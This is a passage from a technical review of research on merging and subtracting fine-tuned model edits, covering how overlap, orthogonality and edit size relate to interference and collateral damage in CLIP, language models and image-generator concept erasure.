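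TSV-Merge keeps only the strongest components of each task and replaces their directions with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular ones. With eight image tasks on a small CLIP model, simply adding the task vectors kept 76.5% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. Discarding the weaker components alone lowered this to 75.2%, while making the directions perpendicular alone raised it to 82.6%. Doing both raised it to 92.3%. The two steps work better together because eight full sets of directions can't all be perpendicular in one layer, so trying to make them perpendicular distorts them badly.

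Little evidence links the score itself to accuracy. Gargiulo and colleagues compared ordinary addition with TSV-Merge on sets of 8, 14 and 20 tasks. TSV-Merge had the lower score and the higher accuracy on every set, but it was designed to lower the score. If eight tasks make the same change to a layer, adding their vectors applies that change eight times. TSV-Merge prevents this by making the directions perpendicular, so some of its accuracy gain may come from avoiding an overshoot rather than from resolving a conflict.

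### Alignment with the merged model

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, report what looks like the opposite result. They measure how much of each task's change lies in the main output directions of the merged change, which is the sum over all tasks. Let Π be the projection onto those directions. The Subspace Alignment Ratio for task *i* is

‖ΠΔᵢ‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖,

averaged over layers. The number of directions is the smallest that reproduces the merged change to within 5% of its length. Within a layer, the square of this ratio is the singular-value-weighted overlap defined earlier, with the squared strengths as weights.

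Across eight image tasks, the ratio ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Its correlation with the share of the fine-tuned model's improvement that the merged model keeps was 0.88. The cosine between a task vector and the merged vector showed no clear correlation with that share. With only eight tasks, the 0.88 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98, and the tasks aren't independent because they all belong to the same merge.

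Tasks that aligned well with the merged model also tended to align with each other. Handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs formed one such group, and two sets of satellite photographs formed another. Cars, textures and scenes aligned poorly with everything and performed worst. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved CLIP least on cars and scenes, so the tasks differ in more than their alignment.

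A task can align fully with the merged model without aligning with the other tasks. If two tasks change a layer with equal strength along perpendicular input and output directions, the merged change contains both output directions, so each task has an alignment ratio of 1 with the merged model and 0 with the other task. The ratio can also be high when merging cancels most of a task's change. If the second task's change is −0.9 times the first's, the merged change is only a tenth of the first, but both tasks still have a ratio of 1 with the merged model.

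### Testing 28 measures on 190 pairs

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, ran the most careful test of pairwise measures. (A different Zhou studied the drift caused by steering.) They fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on 20 image tasks, which gave 190 pairs for each size, and merged every pair with each of five methods. Before merging, they computed 28 measures for each pair, covering the lengths and angles of the task vectors, the overlap of the main directions in each layer, the models' activations and the gradients of their losses. One of these measures is the overlap score, computed from the ten strongest input directions in each layer.

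They then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict accuracy, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful measures to zero. To test it, they held out every pair that involved one task, fitted the weights on the remaining pairs and predicted accuracy for the held-out ones. They repeated this for all 20 tasks. This comes close to the standard set out at the start, because each test involves a task that was not used in the fit.

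The held-out correlation averaged 0.54 for one model size and 0.65 for the other, and ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across methods and sizes. The measures together therefore explain very roughly 30% to 40% of the differences in how well a new task merges with familiar ones. A small neural network given the same measures did slightly worse on the model used to compare the two approaches.

The most useful measures depend on the merging method. On average, two methods shared 64.0% of their five most important measures and agreed on the sign of 79.3% of the weights. The methods fell into two groups by their top five measures. One group contained weight averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE, which randomly drops some entries of each task vector. The other contained ordinary addition and TIES, which discards entries with conflicting signs. Methods in the same group had the same top five measures, while methods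 in different groups had only two of the five in common.

Five measures kept the same sign for every method and both model sizes.

| Measure | Average weight (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Distance between loss gradients | −23.5 |
| Overlap of the strongest input directions | +8.2 |
| Distance between task vectors | −8.1 |
| Cosine between loss gradients | +2.0 |
| Cosine between input gradients | +1.0 |

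Greater overlap goes with better merges, but it has only about a third of the weight of gradient distance. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the held-out correlation by 0.149 and 0.131 in the two models, while leaving out all the subspace measures lowered it by 0.045 and 0.014. For ordinary addition, the merging method closest to negation, leaving out the subspace measures lowered the correlation by 0.041 in one model and raised it by 0.013 in the other.

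Zhou and colleagues describe the gradient result in terms of alignment, but the distance between two gradients also depends on their lengths. The cosine, which ignores length, has less than a tenth of the weight. The size of the gradients may therefore matter more than their direction, though weights on correlated measures are hard to interpret separately. In a small follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept each model closer to its starting parameters. Average accuracy after merging rose by 0.41 points, which is consistent with either explanation.

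### Angles and hidden states in language models

In language models, measures based on whole task vectors have done worse. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, drawn from 64 that were each trained on a different task. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score. They also fine-tuned eight language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In both sets of models, the size of the loss depended strongly on the task but not detectably on the merging method.

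To find out which measures predict the loss, one study merged all 28 pairs of the GLUE versions of Qwen2.5-3B with five methods. Four measures described conflict between the weights: the cosine between task vectors, the share of weights that the two tasks change in opposite directions, and two comparisons of the sizes of the changes. None of the 20 correlations with the loss was significant, with *p*-values from 0.085 to 0.979.

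With 28 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak relation. The *p*-values imply that the correlation with the cosine was at most about 0.22 in size for any method. The four measures compare the weights entry by entry or as a single list and don't use principal angles, so the result provides little evidence about the layer-by-layer overlap that Zhou and colleagues found mildly useful.

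Cao and colleagues got better results with a functional measure, the distance between the fine-tuned models' last-layer hidden states on the same inputs. This distance was significantly related to the loss for four of the five methods (*p* between 0.001 and 0.006), which corresponds to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. The exception was DARE, whose results were erratic.

One task may account for much of this correlation. The model trained on WNLI, a pronoun-resolution test, had hidden states far from those of nearly all the others, and WNLI was also the task most harmed when all eight models were merged by averaging, with its score falling from 73% to 38%. Hidden-state distance did not predict some other failures. In one group of Mistral adapters, the task with the most distant hidden states lost about 70% to 80% of its score, as expected, but two tasks with below-average distances also lost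 between 30% and 58%.

They also derive a limit on merging. Let *s* be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two of the fine-tuned models, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. No merged model can be closer than *s*/2 to both members of that pair, so its mean squared distance from at least one of them is at least *s*²/4. The theorem adds that some weighted average of the models stays within

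*s*² · *d* / (2(*d* + 1))

of all of them, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In a large model this is almost *s*²/2. The paper's introduction calls this larger value the lower limit, but the theorem gives it as a distance that one can achieve.

The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality alone. The other half assumes that every weighted average of the models has an equally low training loss, and that hidden states therefore change linearly with the weights. Equal losses don't imply linearity, and if every average performed well, there would be no collapse to explain. Neither half gives the drop in accuracy for a given distance.

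*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) also concludes that angles between weight changes are weak predictors of interference. The researchers trained adapters on different subjects for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then merged them in twos and threes. One method averaged the changes directly, and the other averaged their directions and lengths separately. They reasoned that the second method should do better if differences in direction caused the interference, but the two performed practically identically.

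This result is hard to use because the merged models answered almost no questions correctly. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, they scored about 0.5% with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral. In a separate check on three subjects, Llama with a single adapter averaged 12.4%, compared with 0.7% without one. When every merge scores close to zero, no measure can predict which merges do better. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the failure to interactions in shared non-linear representations, but they didn't measure those interactions.

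### How far the weights move

The studies so far test whether a merged model keeps its new skills. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, test whether it loses skills the starting model had, which is much closer to collateral damage. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who erased artistic styles.) They compared merged language models with the starting model on six general benchmarks. Of 22 merges, 15 stayed within about a point of the starting model or improved on it. The other seven either fell more than ten points below it or could no longer predict ordinary text.

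Their predictor is the variance of the task vectors. At each weight, they average the squared changes made by the *K* specialists and subtract the square of the average change. With two specialists this is a quarter of the squared difference between their changes. Averaging the variance over the weights gives *Ī*, and the score is

*c*√(*Ī*/*K*),

where *c* is the factor by which they multiply the average task vector before adding it to the starting weights, normally 1/*K*. The formula treats the disagreement between specialists as random noise, some of which survives averaging. Computing it needs only the weights and takes a few minutes.

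The researchers set a threshold of 0.0019 after measuring nine merges. In the full set of 22, five of the seven destructive merges exceeded it and none of the harmless ones did. The researchers also predicted 14 outcomes before testing the models and got 12 right. The table shows six informative cases, with average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Specialists merged | Score (× 1,000) | Starting model | Merged model |
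|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, code (7B) | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Maths, code, instructions (7B) | 0.042 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Maths, finance (7B) | 0.653 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Code, code with instructions (7B) | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Japanese, biomedicine, 1 billion tokens each (1.5B) | 0.699 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| Japanese, biomedicine, 2 billion tokens each (1.5B) | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the two wrong predictions. If two specialists have both moved a long way in the same direction, their variance is low but their average change is large. Total power, which is the average squared change without subtracting the mean, and the squared size of the average change each separate all 22 outcomes perfectly. So the variance seems to work mainly because it tends to be large when the changes are large.

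The angle between task vectors contributes little to the differences in score. For two task vectors of equal length, the variance is proportional to 1 minus their cosine. The maths and code vectors have a cosine of about 0.26, so making them perpendicular without changing their length would raise the score by about 16%. The scores of the 22 merges differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

The maths and code specialists also allow a direct test, because changing *c* changes the size of the edit without changing any angles. Average accuracy was 63.4% with *c* at 0.3, 49.5% at 0.5 and 28.8% at 1. When Lee and colleagues shrank the average vector to 2.2% of its length, accuracy was 68.1%, the same as the starting model's. The second row of the table is consistent with these results. Their procedure shortens every task vector to match the shortest, so adding a specialist that had presumably changed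 little also shrank the maths and code changes, and the damage disappeared.

Measures of direction predicted destructive merges worse than chance. A measure at chance would give a randomly chosen destructive merge a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one with probability 0.5. That probability was 0.98 for the variance score, 0.25 for the share of the variance that comes from opposite signs, and 0.08 for general disagreement in direction. The specialists in destructive merges were more similar in direction than those in harmless ones. This may only reflect which specialists had changed most, since all seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models and five of them included a code specialist.

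Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with many more merges. They took 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four language models, merged up to 12 at a time with six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Merging all 12 with ordinary task arithmetic raised the average score by 1.0 point over the starting model. TSV-Merge lowered it by 2.4 points, TIES by 4.3, and Iso-C, which Marczak and colleagues designed to improve subspace alignment, by 5.4.

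The methods that did badly also moved the weights much further. Task arithmetic, which in this study effectively averages the task vectors, usually stayed within a distance of 50 from the starting weights. TSV-Merge, TIES and Iso-C often moved the smaller models by 100 to 300 and the larger ones by more than 300. Hitit and colleagues call the correlation between distance and damage strong but don't give a coefficient. We can't tell from this comparison whether making the directions perpendicular helped or hurt, because the methods that reshape the subspaces also made larger edits.

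### Why the signs differ

TSV-Merge was far better than ordinary addition on image tasks and worse on language models, but scoring well required different things in the two tests. On Gargiulo and colleagues' eight image tasks, the unmodified CLIP model averaged 48% and the fine-tuned models averaged 93%, so a merged model had to differ greatly from the unmodified one to do well. In Hitit and colleagues' language-model tests, only a quarter of the fine-tuned models beat the starting model, and a merge that hardly changed the starting model was already close to the best result.

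How well matched two task vectors look can depend on whether the merged model is judged on the skills gained in fine-tuning or on those of the starting model. If two task vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* are averaged, the squared distance from the merged weights to either fine-tuned model is (1 − *c*)/2, which falls as the vectors align. The squared distance to the starting weights is (1 + *c*)/2, which rises. If loss grew equally in every direction, alignment would help the new skills and harm the old ones by the same amount. This would explain why similarity helps in the image studies, while Lee and colleagues found more agreement among the specialists in destructive merges.

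The effect of overlap also depends on how the vectors are combined. If they are added at full strength, the merged weights differ from those of the first fine-tuned model by exactly the second task vector. When the first skill is sensitive only to changes along its own task vector, the resulting loss is proportional to *c*², so overlap does harm whether the vectors agree or conflict, as Gargiulo and colleagues assume in their score. With averaging, agreement brings the merged weights closer to both fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues' results partly fit this, since subspace overlap has a weight of +10.4 for averaging and only +3.5 for addition.

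Subspace overlap also doesn't show whether two changes agree within the subspaces they share. Suppose two tasks use the same two components in a layer, but the second task reverses the sign of one of them. Their input and output subspaces are identical, so every overlap score is 1, but the cosine between the two changes is zero. Averaging the changes keeps one component in full and cancels the other. To distinguish this case from two identical changes, a measure would need the signed strengths along the shared directions.

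Even perpendicular input directions don't keep two changes apart. A LoRA adapter changes a layer by *BA*, where *A* reads from the input *h* and *B* writes to the output. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) gives the dot product of two adapters' outputs as

*h*ᵀ*A*₁ᵀ*B*₁ᵀ*B*₂*A*₂*h*.

If the adapters read from perpendicular directions but write to the same one, Gargiulo and colleagues' score is zero. An input with a component along each reading direction still activates both adapters, and their outputs add or cancel. Whether this happens depends on *h*, and therefore on the prompt.

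### From adding skills to removing them

Hitit and colleagues' formula covers negation as well as merging, but they tested only merging. The finding that size matters is the most likely to carry over to negation, because reversing an edit doesn't change its length. As with weight drift, similar targets produce a longer combined edit unless the developer scales it down. The robot experiments also fit the finding about size, since changing the scale of an edit often determined whether the damage was slight or the model collapsed completely.

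Lee and colleagues' threshold doesn't carry over to negation, because they calibrated it on averages of language models. Reversing the sign of an edit also reverses the sign of the first-order part of the damage. And while an averaged model lies between models that work, negation moves the weights away from all of them, into a region where nobody has trained a model.

Findings about how well merged skills survive are harder to apply to removal. Overlap between virology and immunology might help a merged model keep both, but it could also mean that subtracting virology suppresses immunology. Overlap, which has a positive weight in Zhou and colleagues' study, could then predict collateral damage. Their 20 image models would allow a direct test. Subtracting each of the 190 pairs of task vectors and scoring the 18 remaining tasks would give 3,420 measurements of damage to skills that should stay.

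The gradient measures would also need to change. Zhou and colleagues compare the gradients of two fine-tuned models, each on its own task. For removal, the relevant gradients are those for the abilities to be kept, computed at the original weights. Hidden-state distance has a similar limitation, since it compares two fine-tuned models without measuring how either one's fine-tuning affects a third skill.

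## Experiments that force edits to be orthogonal

A correlation between overlap and damage can't show that the overlap causes the damage. A stronger test is to keep the concepts fixed, make the edits orthogonal and measure whether the damage falls. Ideally nothing else would change, but constraining an edit's direction often weakens the removal too. Several teams have run versions of this test since 2025. Some found large benefits and others found none, partly because they made different things orthogonal.

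### Weights, shifts, gradients and inputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix, and two edits each add one component to that matrix, *b*₁*a*₁ᵀ and *b*₂*a*₂ᵀ. The second edit changes the layer's output on *x* by (*a*₂·*x*)*b*₂, so *a*₂ determines which inputs it affects and *b*₂ determines the direction of the change. Let δ be the gradient of the loss on *x* with respect to the layer's output. Each kind of orthogonality requires a different quantity to be zero.

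| What is orthogonal | Quantity that must be zero |
|---|---|
| The two weight changes | (*a*₁·*a*₂)(*b*₁·*b*₂) |
| The two activation shifts on *x* | (*a*₁·*x*)(*a*₂·*x*)(*b*₁·*b*₂) |
| The second edit and the loss gradient on *x* | (*a*₂·*x*)(δ·*b*₂) |
| The second edit's reading direction and *x* | *a*₂·*x* |

Only the first condition can be checked without data, and it guarantees none of the others. Perpendicular activation shifts can't reinforce or cancel each other, but both still move the output, so two shifts of length 1 together move it by about 1.41. Gradient orthogonality keeps the loss on *x* unchanged to first order. The last condition is the strictest for a given input because it leaves the layer's output on *x* exactly as it was, so the second and third conditions also hold.

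### Continual Orthogonal Projection

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* applies the last condition to language models that receive one removal request after another. The method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), tries to stop each new request from changing what earlier requests did. To first order, a weight change Δ*W* in one layer changes the loss of an earlier request by the average of

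δᵀ(Δ*W* *x*)

over the texts in that request. If Δ*W* *x* is zero for every input *x* that those texts produced at the layer, every term vanishes, whatever the value of δ. COP therefore stores an orthonormal basis *V* of these inputs and replaces each new gradient *G* with

*G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ).

Multiplying this by any vector in the span of *V* gives zero. If the condition holds at every layer, the result is exact for steps of any size, because the first layer's output on an earlier text is unchanged, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on up to the final output.

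The experiments only approximate orthogonality. COP keeps at most 256 new directions per layer for each request, and the optimiser rescales the weight changes after the projection, so they are no longer exactly orthogonal to the stored inputs.

The tests used five requests and four unlearning methods, each with and without COP. One method, IDK, trains the model to answer "I don't know". On TOFU, each request removed two fictional authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people, each request removed four people from a 3-billion-parameter model. The last two columns below give the share of words in the removed answers that the model still predicts correctly. Before any removal, this share was 97% on TOFU and 66% on RWKU.

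| Benchmark | Method | Utility, plain | Utility, with COP | Words predicted, plain | Words predicted, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 30% | 63% |
| | NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 63% | 56% |
| | SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 65% | 69% |
| | IDK | 0.037 | 0.465 | 49% | 59% |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.366 | 0.485 | 9% | 21% |
| | NPO | 0.603 | 0.605 | 30% | 20% |
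| | SimNPO | 0.620 | 0.720 | 42% | 44% |
| | IDK | 0.559 | 0.569 | 28% | 29% |

COP raised utility in all eight comparisons, but in six of them the model also forgot less. The difference was largest for gradient ascent on TOFU, where the model with COP could still predict about half of the words that the plain version had removed. But weaker forgetting doesn't explain the whole gain. Plain gradient ascent reduced utility to 0.467 after only two requests, covering four authors, when the model still predicted 66% of the words it was meant to forget. With COP, utility fell to about the same level after five requests, covering ten authors, when the model still predicted 63% of the words.

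The comparisons for NPO and IDK on TOFU are less well controlled. The settings for each version were tuned separately, and the two versions already differed after the first request, when COP has nothing to project away. SimNPO on RWKU is the best controlled comparison. The two versions were almost identical after the first request and forgot similar amounts by the fifth, but utility was 0.10 higher with COP.

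Another experiment on TOFU protected 16, 64 or 256 directions per request. Utility rose with the number of protected directions for all four methods, while a measure of how easily the model reproduces the removed answers stayed nearly constant. A trend across three settings is better evidence than a single comparison, although each result comes from one training run.

It is less clear why protecting earlier removals should preserve other abilities. The paper's explanation is that later requests would otherwise keep suppressing material that the model has already forgotten, which fits the cascading degradation described earlier. But the projection also shields retained texts directly. It limits the change in a layer's output on a retained input *x* to

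Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*x*,

so the more of *x* that lies in the protected subspace, the less it changes. Questions about the authors to be kept look much like questions about the authors already removed. And by the fifth request, COP may be protecting 1,024 directions in layers whose inputs mostly have 2,048 dimensions. The benefit could therefore come from protecting directions that all such questions share. Protecting the inputs from an unrelated set of questions instead would distinguish the two explanations.

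A new request can also be too similar to earlier ones for the layer to learn the removal. If the new request's inputs lie entirely within the protected subspace, the projected gradient is zero.

### DyME: orthogonal weights and orthogonal shifts

*DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) compared two kinds of orthogonality in one system. They trained a separate LoRA adapter to erase each concept from Stable Diffusion and switched on only the adapters for concepts named in the prompt. During training, one penalty discouraged any two adapters from shifting the cross-attention outputs in similar directions on real prompts. A second penalty applied to the weights alone.

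In the main ablation, Liu and colleagues used prompts that named two targets and measured the share of pictures that still showed at least one of them. They also tried an older weight constraint, which makes only the adapters' output matrices orthogonal.

| Orthogonality imposed on | Pictures still showing a target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| Weights (their penalty) | 34.5% |
| Weights (output matrices only) | 19.0% |
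| Activation shifts | 8.5% |
| Activation shifts and output matrices | 8.5% |
| Activation shifts and weights (their penalty) | 2.0% |

Making the shifts orthogonal helped far more than making the weights orthogonal, and adding the output-matrix constraint to orthogonal shifts didn't help further. With five targets in a prompt, the two penalties together lowered the failure rate from 58.5% to 6.0%.

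These results concern whether removals work together, not whether they damage other concepts. Prompts that name no target activate no adapter, so the retention score matched the unedited generator's 70.5% both with and without the penalties.

The benefit also depended on how Liu and colleagues combined the adapters. Their system makes a separate prediction with each active adapter and averages the predictions. When they merged the adapters or alternated between them instead, an average of 53% of the pictures still showed a target, even with both penalties. This is worse than averaging predictions with no orthogonality. A developer who wants to store ten removals permanently in one set of weights can't average predictions this way, so the improvement from 40% to 2% may not carry over.

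The printed formulas don't quite impose orthogonality either. The first penalty rewards 1 minus the cosine between two shifts, which is largest when the shifts are opposite, not perpendicular. This matters little for a large set of adapters, because the average pairwise cosine among *n* shifts can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1). The weight penalty has a minus sign that would make training increase the overlap it is supposed to reduce. The sign is probably a misprint, but if the code contains it too, the comparison is unfair to weight orthogonality.

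To justify their design, Liu and colleagues report that static methods, which store all the removals in one model, collapse when they remove more than about five concepts. As the number of removed CIFAR-100 classes rose from 5 to 20, accuracy on other classes fell from 78% to 15% for MACE and from 67% to 5% for ESD. SPM's accuracy on other classes stayed at 85% to 90%, but its average removal failure rate on five targets rose from 15% to 48%.

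### Rotating the weights

Other experiments contradict a general limit of about five concepts. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion at once. In their tests, MACE still produced recognisable pictures of other celebrities 92% of the time after 100 removals. Faces may be easier to separate than the CIFAR-100 classes that Liu and colleagues tested, such as beavers, otters and seals.

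Sun and colleagues use "orthogonal" in a different sense. They multiply a weight matrix *W* by an orthogonal matrix *P*, which rotates all its columns together and keeps their lengths and the angles between them. They don't make the edits for different celebrities orthogonal to each other. They base their method on a small experiment with pictures of cats. Halving all the weights in the cross-attention layers hardly affected the cats, whereas a small shared rotation changed what the pictures showed. Rotating each column separately ruined the image quality.

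The best rotation has an exact solution. For each celebrity, the developer chooses an anchor, in this case simply the word "celebrity". The rotation should move the outputs for the targets onto those for the anchors and leave the outputs for retained concepts in place. If the columns of *A* are the current outputs and those of *B* the desired ones, the rotation that minimises ‖*PA* − *B*‖ is

*P* = *UQ*ᵀ, where *BA*ᵀ = *U*Σ*Q*ᵀ

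is a singular value decomposition. With many targets, these one-by-one demands conflict, so Sun and colleagues replaced them with a single condition on the subspace that all the targets span. They still treated the retained concepts one by one. The table shows the results for 100 removed celebrities. The unedited model produced recognisable pictures of the retained ones 97.5% of the time.

| Edit | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
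|---|---|---|
| UCE (adds a matrix) | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| SPEED (adds a matrix) | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Rotation, targets one by one | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| Rotation, targets and retained concepts as subspaces | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Rotation, only targets as a subspace | 3.4% | 94.4% |

Rotation alone does slightly worse than SPEED on both measures. The method beats SPEED only when the subspace condition is added, and no experiment combines that condition with an additive edit. So the results support treating a group of targets as one subspace more clearly than they support rotation. This agrees with the linear algebra, in which the joint span of the removed concepts determines the loss.

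A rotation can also damage retained concepts that overlap with the targets. It must turn the targets' outputs within some plane, and any retained concept with a component in that plane turns too.

### Weakening edits that overlap

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use the overlap score itself to adjust the edits. Like DyME, GRACE trains one adapter per concept for an image generator. It estimates a subspace for each concept from the activations on 500 prompts and computes the overlap score for every pair. When several targets are active, it multiplies the output of each adapter by

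1/(1 + *Ō*),

where *Ō* is the adapter's average overlap with the other active targets. An average overlap of 0.25 reduces an adapter to 80% of its strength.

This weighting makes repeated edits smaller but doesn't make them orthogonal. If two concepts have the same subspace and identical adapters, each adapter runs at half strength and the total is correct. With 50 such concepts, each adapter still runs at half strength, so the total is 25 times too large. Gong and colleagues divide by the number of active targets so that adding targets doesn't weaken every edit, but as a result the correction fails when many targets coincide.

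A classifier recognised retained celebrities in 90.1% of the unedited model's pictures, and in 88.7%, 86.9% and 83.0% after GRACE removed 10, 20 and 50 celebrities. SPEED scored 87.8%, 85.6% and 81.2%. No experiment tests GRACE without the overlap weighting, so the weighting's contribution to this small advantage is unknown. Comparing the figures with those of Sun and colleagues doesn't help, because SPEED lost 9.0 points after 50 removals in one study and 2.4 in the other.

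A different geometric part of GRACE has better support. During training, GRACE penalizes each adapter for changing activations outside the target's own subspace. When Gong and colleagues removed nudity without this penalty, the distance between the edited and original models' pictures on harmless prompts (the FID score) rose from 19.3 to 28.3. The model produced no nudity in either case, so the difference isn't due to stronger removal. Unlike the DyME ablation, this one changes the geometry of an edit and measures damage to retained content, but it covers only one removal.

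### Guaranteed orthogonality without a benefit

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, guaranteed orthogonality instead of encouraging it. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied the erasure of artistic styles.) They trained adapters that each taught the image generator SDXL one of 30 new concepts, then merged every pair. At each layer, a random mask assigned each output coordinate to only one of the two adapters. The two outputs share no coordinates, so they are orthogonal for every input.

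Masking also deletes half of each adapter's output, which could lower image quality regardless of orthogonality. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ordinary dropout as a control, which deletes the same share but lets the two masks overlap. Five people compared the pictures from all 435 pairs of concepts. They preferred the orthogonal version to ordinary dropout in 52.7% of cases, and preferred simple addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3%. With 1,740 comparisons, 52.7% is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but the benefit is tiny. Automatic measures of image quality gave the same ranking.

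Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality alone doesn't separate the meanings of two adapters, and that some interference may improve the pictures. Orthogonality may not be enough because the next layer mixes the coordinates again, so a unit that adds a coordinate from each adapter responds to both. They didn't report the angles between the adapters' outputs before masking, so we can't tell how much interference there was to remove. They also tested only whether two added concepts appear together, not whether a third one gets worse.

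In the robot experiments, making two subtracted task vectors exactly perpendicular also didn't prevent collapse. The vectors were already almost perpendicular. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, found even smaller cosines, but with hardly any interference.

One experiment used seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture but different training data. Each version had a separate adapter trained for each of eight image tasks. For each task, the seven adapters were added together and the sum was applied to all seven versions. Accuracy averaged 90.06% with the sum, compared with 90.34% when each version had only its own adapter and 59.85% with no adapter. When a version's own adapter was left out of the sum, the other six changed its average accuracy by only 0.06 points.

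The average absolute cosine between adapters for different versions was 0.0013. Being nearly orthogonal isn't enough to explain why they didn't interfere, because the robot vectors were also almost perpendicular and interfered severely. Adapters trained for another model may act like small random changes, but the study has no random edit of equal size to compare them with. Watanabe and colleagues warn that a low cosine doesn't establish functional independence. They also trained a single adapter for all seven versions, which reached 89.34%. One weight change can therefore affect every version, so an adapter trained for one version isn't automatically ineffective on the others.

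### What the successful methods have in common

The methods that clearly reduced interference or damage all chose their directions from the model's activations on real inputs. COP uses the inputs from earlier requests, DyME compares shifts on actual prompts, and GRACE estimates each concept's subspace from activations. OSRM, which Haobo Zhang and Jiayu Zhou introduced in *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025), applies the same idea to merging. Before fine-tuning an adapter on one task, it chooses reading directions along which activations from other tasks are as small as possible. The adapter then barely responds to those tasks' inputs, even if its weights aren't perpendicular to those of the other adapters. Zhang and Zhou report that merged language models performed better across eight datasets, with no loss of accuracy on the individual tasks.

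COP and OSRM both make the edit's reading directions perpendicular to the inputs they protect, but they protect different inputs. For collateral damage, the relevant inputs would be those of the abilities to keep, such as translation. COP protects these only as far as they resemble texts it has already removed. Perpendicular shifts are a weaker safeguard, because two removals can shift the activations for translation in perpendicular directions and both do harm.

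Using real inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the random masks also guaranteed perpendicular outputs on every real input and achieved almost nothing. It may also matter when the constraint is applied. COP, DyME, GRACE and OSRM all constrain the edit before or during training, so training can still produce an effective edit within the remaining directions. The masks and the robot projections changed finished edits. TSV-Merge also makes finished task vectors orthogonal, but it still improved merging on image tasks, perhaps because it prevents an overshoot.

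No experiment has separated the effect of perpendicular shifts from the effect of training with the penalties. One could train a set of DyME's adapters without the penalties, make their shifts on real prompts perpendicular afterwards, and compare them with a set trained with the penalties. If only the set trained with the penalties worked, the improvement would come from how the adapters adjust to the constraint during training, and one could infer little about it from the angles between finished edits.

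## Experiments that trace damage the angles miss

The angle between two edits is a single number, so it can predict their interference only if that interference is fixed for that pair. Several studies from 2026 compared the outputs and activations of edited models directly and found that interference also depends on the prompt, the layers after the edit, weights that no edit has changed, and how often concepts occur together. Most of this evidence again comes from merging.

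### The same two edits on different prompts

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured interference in a model's outputs separately for each kind of prompt. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, scaled the task vectors to equal length and merged them in pairs.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If edits A and B acted independently, their effects on the logits would add, which gives the prediction

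ℓ(A) + ℓ(B) − ℓ(unedited).

The interaction ratio compares this prediction with the merged model's actual output:

*R* = distance(merged, prediction) / distance(merged, unedited).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. Zhu and colleagues averaged the numerator and denominator separately over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of scales. A ratio of zero means the single edits completely explain the merged output. The table compares two merges that share a code adapter.

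| Prompts | Code + safety | Code + maths | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8.5% | 2.5% | +6.0 |
| Instructions | 9.3% | 1.7% | +7.6 |
| Safety | 6.2% | 4.2% | +2.0 |
| Maths | 3.0% | 2.9% | +0.1 |

The weights and the angles between them are the same in every row, so a measure computed from the weights alone would give the same difference for code prompts as for maths prompts. The difference on code prompts was +9.5 points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and +4.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, so it isn't limited to one small model.

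The ratio covers only the first token of the answer, which exaggerates the contrast between prompts. When Zhu and colleagues scored whole reference answers to public test problems, the difference was +3.7 points on code and +1.9 on maths. They also ran the code the models wrote, but those results were too noisy to show whether the two merges differed.

The difference between the two merges depended as much on the prompt's format as on its subject. On 60 public code problems in plain text, the difference was +6.9 points. It fell to +0.3 for the same problems in the instruction template used to train the adapters. In Qwen's own chat template, which was not used to train them, it rose to +12.5, although the researchers had predicted a fall.

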